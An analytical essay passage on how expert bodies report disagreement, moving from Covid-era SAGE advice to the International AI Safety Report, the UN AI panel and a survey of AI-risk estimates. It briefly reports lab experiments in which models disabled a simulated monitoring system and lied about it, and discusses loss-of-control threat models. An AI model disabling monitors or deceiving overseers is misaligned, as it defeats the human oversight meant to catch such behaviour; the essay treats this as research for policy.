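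The mean of the five experts' answers (10.6%) therefore justifies buying the vaccine, but the median (2%) and the geometric mean of the odds (2.7%) do not.

The experts' disagreement matters here only because of the price. With other prices and the same loss, it might make no difference.

| Price of the precaution | Decision threshold | Experts whose estimates are above it |
|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 0.05% | All five |
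| £5 billion | 5% | Two |
| £50 billion | 50% | None |

All five experts' estimates justify any price below £100 million, and none justifies a price above £40 billion. A panel that knows the price can therefore tell the minister whether the disagreement affects her decision.

The same is true of a range. If the panel could agree only that the probability was between 6% and 40%, she should buy, because even at 6% her expected loss is £6 billion. If it agreed on 0.1% to 4%, she should not buy.

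### Choosing when the threshold is inside the range

The experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 40%, which includes the threshold. If the minister doesn't know how much weight each expert deserves, she may not want to average the estimates. She could instead use a rule that needs only the lowest and highest.

The most cautious rule is to act on the highest estimate in the range. At 40%, her expected loss is £40 billion, so she buys. Under this rule she would buy whenever the top of the range was above 5%, so a single expert's high estimate could determine her decision.

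Another rule is minimax regret. Her regret is how much worse off a choice leaves her than the best choice she could have made had she known the true probability, and she picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smaller. If the probability is 0.1%, buying costs her £5 billion to avoid an expected loss of £0.1 billion, so her regret is £4.9 billion. If it is 40%, not buying leaves her with an expected loss of £40 billion that she could have avoided for £5 billion, so her regret is £35 billion.

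| Choice | Regret if the probability is 0.1% | Regret if it is 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | £4.9 billion | 0 | £4.9 billion |
| Do not buy | 0 | £35 billion | £35 billion |

She buys, because £4.9 billion is much less than £35 billion. This rule takes some account of the cost of a false alarm, which the first rule ignores. But with two options it amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold, so the three experts in the middle have no influence. If the panel had not invited the expert who answered 40%, the range would have been 0.1% to 10%. The minister would still have bought the vaccine, but only just, because her largest regret would have been £4.9 billion if she bought it and £5 billion if she didn't. If the panel had also left out the expert who answered 10%, she would not have bought it.

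She also has to apply the rule to the experts' probabilities, not directly to the outcomes. If she buys the vaccine and the virus never spreads, she will regret spending £5 billion. If she doesn't buy it and the virus spreads, she will regret an avoidable loss of £95 billion. Comparing those two regrets would lead her to buy however unlikely the spread was, so the experts' estimates would not affect her decision.

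If she can wait, she can work out how much settling the dispute would be worth. Suppose she gives each expert a one-in-five chance of being right. If she decides now, she buys at £5 billion. If she could first find out who was right, she would buy only if one of the two experts above 5% was right. Otherwise she would accept an expected loss of £0.1 billion, £1 billion or £2 billion, depending on which of the other three was right. Her average cost would be £2.6 billion, about £2.4 billion less than if she bought now, so she should be willing to pay up to that difference for research that identified the right expert, if the delay did no harm.

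### Planning for the worst case

All these rules need the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss. British ministers had neither figure for a lockdown in 2020. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, finds that the government had no economic equivalent of SAGE. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that her department had modelled individual measures, such as the effect of school closures on parents' work. It had no estimate of what a lockdown would cost in jobs or economic activity, or of the cost of not having one. She thought too many things were unknown, including how people would behave. Ministers could not have calculated a threshold even if every modeller had agreed on the course of the epidemic.

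British governments have instead planned for a reasonable worst case. This resembles the most cautious rule, except that officials leave out outcomes they consider too far-fetched. In July 2009 the government published a worst case for swine flu of 65,000 deaths in the UK. By the following March, 457 people had died. People who had mistaken the worst case for a forecast then had a reason to discount the next worst case the government published.

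Ministers adopted a worst case for the new coronavirus at a COBR meeting on 29 January 2020. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *Novel Coronavirus Outbreak (M) (2)* (2023), Whitty told them this worst case was similar to the one for pandemic flu, which assumed more than 800,000 deaths. He put its likelihood at 10%, but SAGE had not agreed this figure. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the meeting and concluded that the government should prepare for the worst case.

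A 10% chance of 800,000 deaths means 80,000 expected deaths, even if nobody dies in the other 90% of cases. The meeting ended with seven actions, including a ministerial exercise within a fortnight and a review of local flu plans, but none was for SAGE to agree a probability.

Ministers and officials also stressed that the worst-case assumptions should stay secret. Someone pointed out that it might be awkward to keep telling the public that the risk was low once the UK had confirmed cases. Hancock said that any change to the risk assessment was up to the chief medical officer, but later in the meeting he said that raising it from "low" to "moderate" would need clearance from Downing Street.

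All four UK governments knew that in the worst case the virus could infect up to 80% of the population. Yet they did so little over the next few weeks that Hallett calls February 2020 a "lost month" (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

There are two explanations for the delay. An April 2020 Reuters investigation, reprinted in Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*, found that the advisers realised early on that the virus could be devastating but did not clearly signal their growing fears for more than two months. The official risk level stayed at "moderate" until 12 March. The other explanation comes from Whitty, who told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that many people in Downing Street did not understand exponential growth. In mid-March the UK had reported only 590 cases and 10 deaths, but if deaths double every three days, 10 become 1,280 in three weeks.

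Both explanations could be true. An official who read that the risk was moderate, and saw that ten people had died, had two reasons to wait. A 10% figure that SAGE had never agreed on may not have been enough to change his mind.

### Hospital beds as a threshold

In March the modellers began comparing their estimates with the number of hospital beds, which ministers could easily understand. On 13 March Neil Ferguson emailed two colleagues to suggest asking SAGE how far demand would exceed the health service's maximum capacity even if the planned measures worked as well as possible. John Edmunds, another modeller on SAGE, wrote that delaying the epidemic was pointless without much more aggressive measures.

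Early on 15 March, Ferguson sent Vallance and Whitty an email headed "Urgent". NHS England had said it could provide 4,700 critical care beds and 20,000 beds on general wards. Ferguson compared this capacity with the demand under several policies and said the government would have to adopt one of two policies to stay within it.

Ministers could use Ferguson's email without an exact forecast of the number of patients, because it showed which policies would keep demand below the limit of 4,700. If every plausible estimate for a policy was above that limit, the policy would fail, just as any probability above 5% would justify buying the vaccine.

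On 10 March, Ferguson emailed a paper directly to a Downing Street adviser. Whitty told the Inquiry that he thought the paper was sensible. But many scientists wanted to give the prime minister their views, and Whitty preferred to have someone pass these on rather than have Downing Street hear from "a random selection of eminent scientists".

Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, says he never met or corresponded with a minister during the pandemic. He believes government advisers should not campaign for particular policies, because scientists have no more democratic right to decide than other citizens and ministers may find it hard to trust an adviser who is also lobbying. He acknowledges that other scientists disagree, especially when a decision is urgent.

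Whitty said he completely agreed with the modellers' concern, so a list of the experts' estimates might not have told ministers much more. Ferguson worried about whether ministers were hearing how urgent the situation was. Whitty thought they were, and pointed out that the prime minister told people to stay at home four days after the modellers' alarmed emails of 12 March. But he admitted that some people in Downing Street had not grasped the urgency. A short written comparison of expected patient numbers with available beds would have been harder to misunderstand than a general warning.

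### Scenarios in the autumn of 2020

In July 2020 officials prepared a new worst case for the winter. The Independent's *Coronavirus* summarises a leaked version, in which 85,000 people could die and infections would peak at 100,000 a day. According to the leaked text, published by The Spectator, SAGE does not decide which scenario the government should plan for. The Cabinet Office gave that advice.

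The plan assumed that infections would stay level from the second half of September until the end of October. On 20 September, Angela McLean's slides for SPI-M showed that infections were still rising. Without immediate and decisive action, she expected the epidemic to exceed the worst case within days, and hospital admissions to pass the first wave's peak by early November. A hospital that had treated the worst case as an upper limit could have run out of beds. A worst case is safer to plan with if the panel also gives the probability that events will exceed it.

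Johnson met dissenting scientists that same day, so he heard their views directly as well as SAGE's advice. Hallett names Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, among the participants. Johnson did not announce a second lockdown for England until 31 October. The meeting may have contributed to the delay, but he was also worried about the economic cost, and the Treasury could not tell him what that was.

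At the press conference on 31 October, officials showed several scenarios for the winter, the worst with about 4,000 deaths a day. The modellers had prepared them in early October, assuming that policy would not change. *SPI M preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020) describes a large epidemic peaking in December at about 2,000 deaths a day, and warns that models can provide only scenarios over such long periods.

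Two days later a Daily Mail headline called the 4,000 figure an "apocalyptic forecast" that could be five times too high (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Extract of article published in the Daily Mail online*, 2023). Officials also corrected two charts in the UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) because of an error in the ranges around SPI-M's separate six-week projections. They said the error did not affect the conclusions.

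Hallett finds that ministers did not understand the difference between scenarios and forecasts, and that they used the scenarios to help justify the lockdown. When deaths did not match the scenarios, journalists and politicians attacked the modellers.

Part of this criticism was unfair, because a lockdown prevents anyone from testing a scenario that assumes no lockdown. But the Mail also claimed that the figure had already proved wrong before the press conference, and the new lockdown could not explain that. The government probably didn't need the 4,000 figure. Another slide compared the ventilator beds patients would need over the next few weeks with the first wave's peak. That comparison was closer to the decision ministers faced, and the public could check it by December.

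### Challenging a consensus

Hancock told MPs in June 2021 that early in the pandemic he had suspected people without symptoms could spread the virus. He did not overrule the scientific consensus because he had no hard evidence against it, and he said he bitterly regretted not doing so. According to the minutes, Vallance told COBR on 29 January 2020 that there was "limited evidence of asymptomatic transmission". This could have meant that scientists had seen a few signs of it, or that they doubted it was happening. A sentence on what the evidence was, and what would follow if it proved right, would have given Hancock something to question.

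Other ministers also found the advice hard to question. According to Hallett, ministers did not generally challenge the experts directly, because they dealt only with intermediaries such as the chief medical officer. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers doubted their ability to understand technical material. Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A minister who confuses the two might hear that a risk has doubled without realising that it has risen from one in a million to two in a million.

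Ministers could also have tried harder to learn what lay behind the advice they received. Arlene Foster, who led the Northern Ireland Executive, told the Inquiry that politicians should be able to see the basis for dissenting views. Hallett agrees that they should examine the material behind a consensus, but found no evidence that politicians in Northern Ireland had asked for SAGE's papers.

Officials who support consensus advice reply that giving ministers more opinions would not help them judge the science. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, thought that if Whitty and Vallance had presented a range of views, the prime minister would have asked which one to listen to, and then relied on one person's opinion instead of a position many experts had tested. Another official, Robert Harrison, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that ministers should start from a common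 analysis, "our best people's best guess", and then debate what to do. He said that reports on the Iraq War, especially the Butler report of 2004, had strengthened this separation between analysis and policy.

Hallett largely sides with these officials. She concludes that the consensus approach was effective on balance and broadened the advice. Medley estimated that it delayed SAGE's advice by two days at most, a delay she considers worthwhile. She also finds that the minutes left out minority opinions that could have been important, and that SAGE stated its confidence only occasionally. Whitty told her SAGE should have done this more thoroughly from the start.

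For future emergencies, Hallett wants minutes to record the consensus, the group's level of confidence, the main uncertainties and their causes. This is a modest change, and some advisers were already doing part of it. When the Scottish and Welsh advisory groups could not reach a consensus, they said so in their advice. The Inquiry did not test whether their ministers made better decisions as a result, but the groups' practice shows that a panel can report a lack of agreement during an emergency.

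### Whether useful advice can be neutral

Hallett also wants advisers to give ministers a set of options, though she insists this is different from making policy. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that useful advice cannot be wholly neutral. Advisers can't study every possible policy, so they have to decide which ones are worth a minister's attention. They also decide which harms to count and how far ahead to look. These choices depend partly on what they think the government should try to achieve.

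The modellers' work in early March 2020 supports her argument. Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. His guess about politics left ministers with less information about a lockdown, although no one had asked him to recommend against one. Woolhouse made a related complaint that a single consensus view gives ministers too few options and steers policy in one direction.

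GO-Science's distinction between advice and decisions is easier to maintain when ministers have said what they want. Robert Hoyle, who headed the Welsh Government's science office, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was, and the answer was essentially to reduce harm. That goal would not help anyone decide whether to model closing schools or protecting care homes first.

Pamuk's argument implies that an adviser who does not explain why she studied some options and not others is hiding a choice that ministers might want to change. Some parts of the advice can still depend less on values than others. Experts can estimate how many people will need a hospital bed without deciding how many deaths are acceptable. The argument also does not justify campaigning, so Ferguson could accept it and still think that advisers should not lobby for a policy.

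A panel can reduce the problem by asking ministers which outcomes matter to them, and by listing the options it did not study. For the poultry virus, it could show what each expert's estimate would imply at several prices, and let the minister supply the actual price.

### The government's response

The UK Government (2026) replied to Hallett's report on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with her 19 formal recommendations. These did not include her advice on recording confidence and uncertainty, and the government said only that it had passed her other findings to its policy teams. It therefore made no specific commitment to change how SAGE reports disagreement.

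One of Hallett's formal recommendations was that during an emergency, governments should routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as early as possible. She allowed exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. The government replied that GO-Science would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as soon as practicably possible", with redactions where necessary.

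It also cautioned more broadly that full disclosure might not be appropriate if, for example, an emergency was so unusual that sharing the advice could cause harm. The government of the day would weigh the risks against factors such as the type of emergency, how mature the advice was, and public opinion.

Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because an early estimate may be badly wrong and people may act on it before the experts can correct it. Whitty thought publication should be the default, though he had concerns about naming scientists who might face abuse. But advice is usually least mature at the start of an emergency, when experts are most likely to disagree. A minister could use that immaturity as a reason to withhold papers that would show how uncertain her advisers were.

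GO-Science told the Inquiry that publishing advice lets outsiders point out mistakes the panel has missed, and that ministers should not feel it limits their choices, since science is only one of the things they consider. Early in the pandemic, the government kept SAGE's minutes secret while ministers said they were following the science. It published them on 29 May 2020, after more than four months of meetings. By then Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which offered its own advice in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London, told the Inquiry that SAGE's initial secrecy was the main reason for forming the group.

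## How frontier AI panels have reported disagreement

SAGE's officials had to decide how much of its advice to publish, and when. The two international panels on frontier AI wrote for publication from the start, so ministers and the public read the same text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both panels discuss ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but neither gives a probability of one in its executive summary.

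### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, describes how it was produced. A team of more than 30 writers sent early drafts to specialists, then sent a complete draft to a group of leading researchers, reviewers from civil society and industry, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build the systems that the report assesses.

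The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the content, so no government or company could veto a sentence, and Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for the result. Governments have more say at the IPCC, where national delegations can propose changes to the summary, as Germany did in 2007.

The process as described includes no vote and no way for a reviewer to publish a dissent if the writers reject her objection. If a company complained about a paragraph on its own products, readers can't tell whether the writers changed it in response.

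According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other contributor. It is therefore not a consensus statement, which made it easier for people who disagree to work on the same text. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of that probability are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

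### Loss of control, jobs and the pace of progress

Bengio's team usually reports a disagreement by describing the opposing views and then saying what divides them.

| Question | One view | Another view | What divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people lose control of AI? | Implausible, because AI will never be capable enough or monitoring will catch it | Likely enough to deserve attention, because the harm could be so severe | What future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them |
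| Will AI reduce employment? | Little effect on total employment | Much lower employment and wages if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | Whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply, and whether new kinds of work will appear |
| How fast will AI improve by 2030? | Progress stalls or slows | Progress continues or accelerates | Whether data, energy and investment run short, and whether AI speeds up AI research |

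Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities this would require but showed early signs of them. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so that judgement is already about a year old in a fast-moving field.

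They list three things that would all have to be true for people to lose control. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it that way, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. A panel could ask each expert for a probability at each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiply the answers. These two experts are invented:

| | Capability | Tendency | Opportunity | All three |
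|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Second expert | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30% |

The second expert's final probability is 30 times the first's. The experts differ by a factor of 4 on capability, 5 on tendency and only 1.5 on opportunity, so research on how capable systems tend to behave would do more to settle their dispute than research on where companies will install them. The six percentages would still be guesses, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. But a minister would learn which step the experts mainly disagree about, whereas from the published text she would learn only that they disagree about all three.

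The disagreement about jobs is partly about whether AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks. Economists who predict a large fall in employment expect it only if this happens, and many of their opponents doubt that it will. The early evidence does not settle the question. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between a job's exposure to AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed jobs, while it held steady or grew among older workers. Both findings can be true, because a fall among young workers may be too small to show up in total employment.

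The writers describe how AI might progress using four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mainly richer countries. Each scenario has a historical comparison. If progress stalls, AI will resemble passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stopped getting faster. If it accelerates, AI will resemble DNA sequencing after 2000. The writers call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement on which is most likely.

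The same chapter does report conflicting probabilities from two groups, at least on a question about technical progress. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

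The chapter also contains a forecast that readers could soon check. Experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In July 2026 the UN panel reported that the best score on the test had already reached 88%. The panel may not have counted the same problems, but the experts seem to have expected much slower progress. No result could show a similar error in the statement that progress might stall, slow, continue or accelerate, because it covers every outcome.

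### Earlier editions

The series began with an interim report in May 2024. According to Bengio in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, more than 70 people contributed to it, including 32 experts nominated by governments and international bodies. The report already described experts as divided over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Computer Weekly noted that it also set out differing opinions on the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control.

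The first full edition followed in January 2025 and covered more subjects than the current one, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition keeps only the risks from the most advanced systems, where the writers thought uncertainty was highest. It also adds the OECD scenarios and the forecasts, to give policymakers a clearer idea of the possible outcomes.

They published an interim update in October 2025, between the two editions. Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* quotes their explanation that AI was advancing too fast for one report a year. In the interview, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year, when models began to show early signs of deception and of detecting when someone was testing them.

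The 2026 edition lists what has changed since January 2025, topic by topic. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, whereas a year earlier the limit was jobs that take less than ten minutes. The section on loss of control describes new experiments but does not report whether they changed any expert's estimate of the danger. If the report had included estimates in both years, readers could have seen whether the new evidence brought the two camps closer together.

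### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help governments with an "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act too early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

To resolve this dilemma, a government would need to know how much the research is worth and how much waiting for it adds to the risk, as the choice about the poultry virus shows. The minister was willing to pay up to £2.4 billion for research that identified the right expert, if the delay did no harm. But suppose the virus might start spreading before the research was finished, and it would then be too late to use the vaccine. Each percentage point that the delay adds to the chance of a £100 billion loss costs her £1 billion on average, so she should wait only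 if the delay adds less than about 2.4 percentage points.

A government deciding whether to wait for better evidence on AI has to make the same comparison, so it needs at least a rough idea of how likely serious harm is in the meantime. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments commissioned the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk. For loss of control, the report provides a good deal of information about severity but very little about likelihood.

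### The UN panel

The UN panel published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (Shein, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, 2026). They serve for three years and are independent of any government, institution or company (NDTV, *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

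The panel is supposed to document both consensus and disagreements without recommending policies. Its report is a consensus statement, with a disclaimer that describes "broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Yet the executive summary mentions no disagreements among experts. It states that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not add that some experts consider such outcomes implausible, although Bengio's other report makes this clear.

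The UN panel also describes the evidence dilemma differently, warning that by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act. In that passage the panel does not mention the downsides of acting too early, so its dilemma looks more like an argument for acting soon.

The panel sometimes explains conflicting evidence too neatly. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel concludes from this contrast that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but American studies of workers of all ages also found no overall effect, as Bengio and colleagues had reported in February. At least part of the contrast may be between young workers and the whole workforce, rather than between the two countries.

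A minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent opinions. The panels share Bengio and other experts, including Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are members of the UN panel and were senior advisers on the February report. Both groups also rely on much of the same research.

The UN report is preliminary. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, shorter briefs will cover fast-moving issues, and the next annual report will inform an intergovernmental meeting in New York in May 2027.

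### "Science currently cannot guarantee"

The best-known sentence about the UN report comes from the press release, in which Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). He cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI.

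In its executive summary, the panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and that some already have. The panel's claim in this passage is narrower than Bengio's in the press release, because an agent can violate an instruction without causing a catastrophe.

His sentence is true whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.001% or 50%, and all five experts on the poultry virus could agree with a similar one.

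| Sentence | Experts who could sign it |
|---|---|
| "The probability of efficient spread is below 5%." | Three (0.1%, 1% and 2%) |
| "Efficient spread is unlikely", where "unlikely" means 0 to 33% | Four (all except 40%) |
| "Science cannot guarantee that the virus will not spread efficiently." | All five |

Everyone agrees with the third sentence because it conveys the least about the danger. If Bengio would have made his statement no matter how small the risk was, it should not change anyone's estimate of that risk. The evidence of deception is a reason to be more worried, but he did not say how much more.

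Governments do learn from the sentence that nobody has proved AI safe. Nobody has proved aircraft safe either, but aviation regulators do without proof because they have an upper limit for the rate of dangerous failures. AI has no comparable limit that experts generally accept. If the panel wrote, "We cannot show that the probability of losing control of AI by 2035 is below 1%", governments could compare that figure with a decision threshold. Members who were confident that the probability was lower would probably refuse to sign, and readers would learn that the panel disagreed.

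Failing to rule out a danger can still justify a precaution. In 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The companies did not need to estimate the probability of an attack, because they judged the safeguards worth having unless the tests ruled the danger out. A much more expensive measure, such as stopping the development of new models, would be harder to justify that way.

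Bengio's wording also puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI is safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. Either choice is a political judgement about which error is worse, but the phrase "science cannot guarantee" makes that judgement sound like a scientific finding.

Journalists simplified the statement. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, attributed the lack of guarantees to the whole panel. Shein's headline said that AI "could cause" catastrophic harm, a fair paraphrase but one that sounds more like a forecast. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, wrongly named science as what could be harmed.

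### The dispute over apocalyptic language

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. On 21 September, members of the UN panel spoke at an event in New York during the General Assembly, and a reporter from the news agency AFP asked about such statements. The Straits Times published the agency's report as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

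Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer develops frontier AI, which gives her a vested interest but doesn't make her wrong. Ressa objected that people talked about AI as if it would either kill everyone or not matter much. She thought the truth was "far more nuanced".

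Ressa herself had used stronger language in July. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes her as saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Her two statements are compatible, since someone can think a risk to humanity is too high without expecting it to happen. But a reader needs some idea of the probability to see how her position differs from Coxon's.

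Bengio separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that knowledge, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. For example, the February report describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated system for monitoring them and then made false statements about what they had done. Scientists know that this happened in a laboratory, but to conclude that people could lose control of AI, they have to extrapolate to more capable systems that operate in the real world without that instruction.

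His distinction resembles the IPCC's between confidence and likelihood. A panel can have high confidence in the laboratory result and low confidence in any estimate of what it means for the future. The IPCC has defined terms for both confidence and likelihood, but the executive summaries of the two AI reports use words such as "likely", "plausible" and "may" without giving the probabilities they stand for. When the UN panel says that something "may" happen, a reader can't tell whether the members were extrapolating or how far.

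### Why the panels give no probability, and who objects

The February report suggests one reason for leaving out a probability of losing control. Bengio and colleagues list detailed models of how loss of control might happen, and estimates of the uncertainty, among the evidence still missing. Sceptics also argue more generally that a number without a sound basis misleads people.

There are probably diplomatic reasons too. Both panels are supposed to inform policy without recommending it, and a government could treat an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe as a recommendation. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific panel needs freedom from political influence to be credible, but must also understand political realities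 if governments are to use its work. A new panel could lose governments' support over a disputed number before it had built a reputation, though Oweke does not discuss this case.

People who are more worried about AI can object that the careful wording understates the danger. The February report says one camp thinks loss of control is "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of its severity. That description could fit someone who puts the probability at 1% or at 60%. If Coxon is right about what AI developers believe, a minister who reads the report will not learn how alarmed some of them are. She may take the missing number as a sign that the danger is small, as with the IPCC's 2007 warning about ice sheets.

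Sceptics can make the opposite complaint, that the panels lend credibility to speculation. A claim that AI could cause extinction sounds more believable in a document reviewed by experts from over 30 countries and international organisations than on a blog. The February report's chapter on risks opens with a warning that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe, but few people who read only a summary or a news story will see it.

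Both complaints would be weaker if the panels said how many experts held each view. "Some experts" could mean three people or half the field. The panel behind the February report could have asked each of its more than 100 contributors, anonymously, whether the probability of losing control of AI was below 1%, between 1% and 10%, or above 10%, with a fourth option for those who thought no number was justified. The result would have represented only the contributors, but readers would at least have known how they were divided.

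## How far experts' estimates of AI risk differ, and whether they can be trusted

An AI panel that wanted to poll its contributors could use the Delphi method. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it between September and November 2025 to survey 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

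The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts answered twice, first assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, then assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

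These are the averages for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe, no new precautions | 95% interval for that average | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous abilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power concentrated among those who own AI | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
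| Companies or states racing to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| AI spreading false information by accident | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With them, five were still above 10% and none was below 5%.

These probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both of the first two. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the categories overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from these figures.

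### How far apart the answers were

The experts roughly agreed about the typical harm, which they rated "substantial" for most risks. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts' greatest disagreement on severity was about the probability of catastrophes. This disagreement was wider for risks with no past cases, such as AI acting against human goals, than for risks like cybercrime.

The intervals in the table show how much the average might have changed if the researchers had surveyed a different group of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. With ten times as many respondents, the intervals would be much narrower, even if the experts disagreed just as much.

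A reader can still use them to work out roughly how far apart the experts were. The interval for dangerous abilities is 9.5 points wide, and 120 experts said they knew about that risk:

standard error of the average = 9.5 ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 2.42 points

standard deviation of the answers = 2.42 × √120 = 26.5 points

The same calculation gives between 20 and 29 points for the other four risks.

A standard deviation of 26.5 is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low answers and a few very high ones. In a hypothetical survey where four fifths of experts said 8% and one fifth said 75%, the average would be 21.4%, the standard deviation 26.8 and the median only 8%. A risk could therefore average more than 20% while most experts put it below 10%. The researchers have made their data public, so a panel could calculate the real medians and print them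 next to the averages.

### Who answered, and what they thought the question was

The researchers could track response rates only for the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

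If worried experts are more likely to reply than others, the average could change a great deal. Suppose a fifth of the experts in a field put the risk at 50% and the rest put it at 5%, so the true average is 14%. If 40% of the worried experts reply but only 15% of the others do, the overall response rate is 20%, as it was here. The worried experts then make up 40% of the respondents, which raises the average to 23% but leaves the median at 5%.

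Asking experts only about their own subjects may also have raised the figures, because people who study a danger probably chose it because they think it is serious. The order changed when the researchers let everyone pick their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Relying too much on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth for severity in its specialists' ratings. No more than 27% of the experts picked any one risk.

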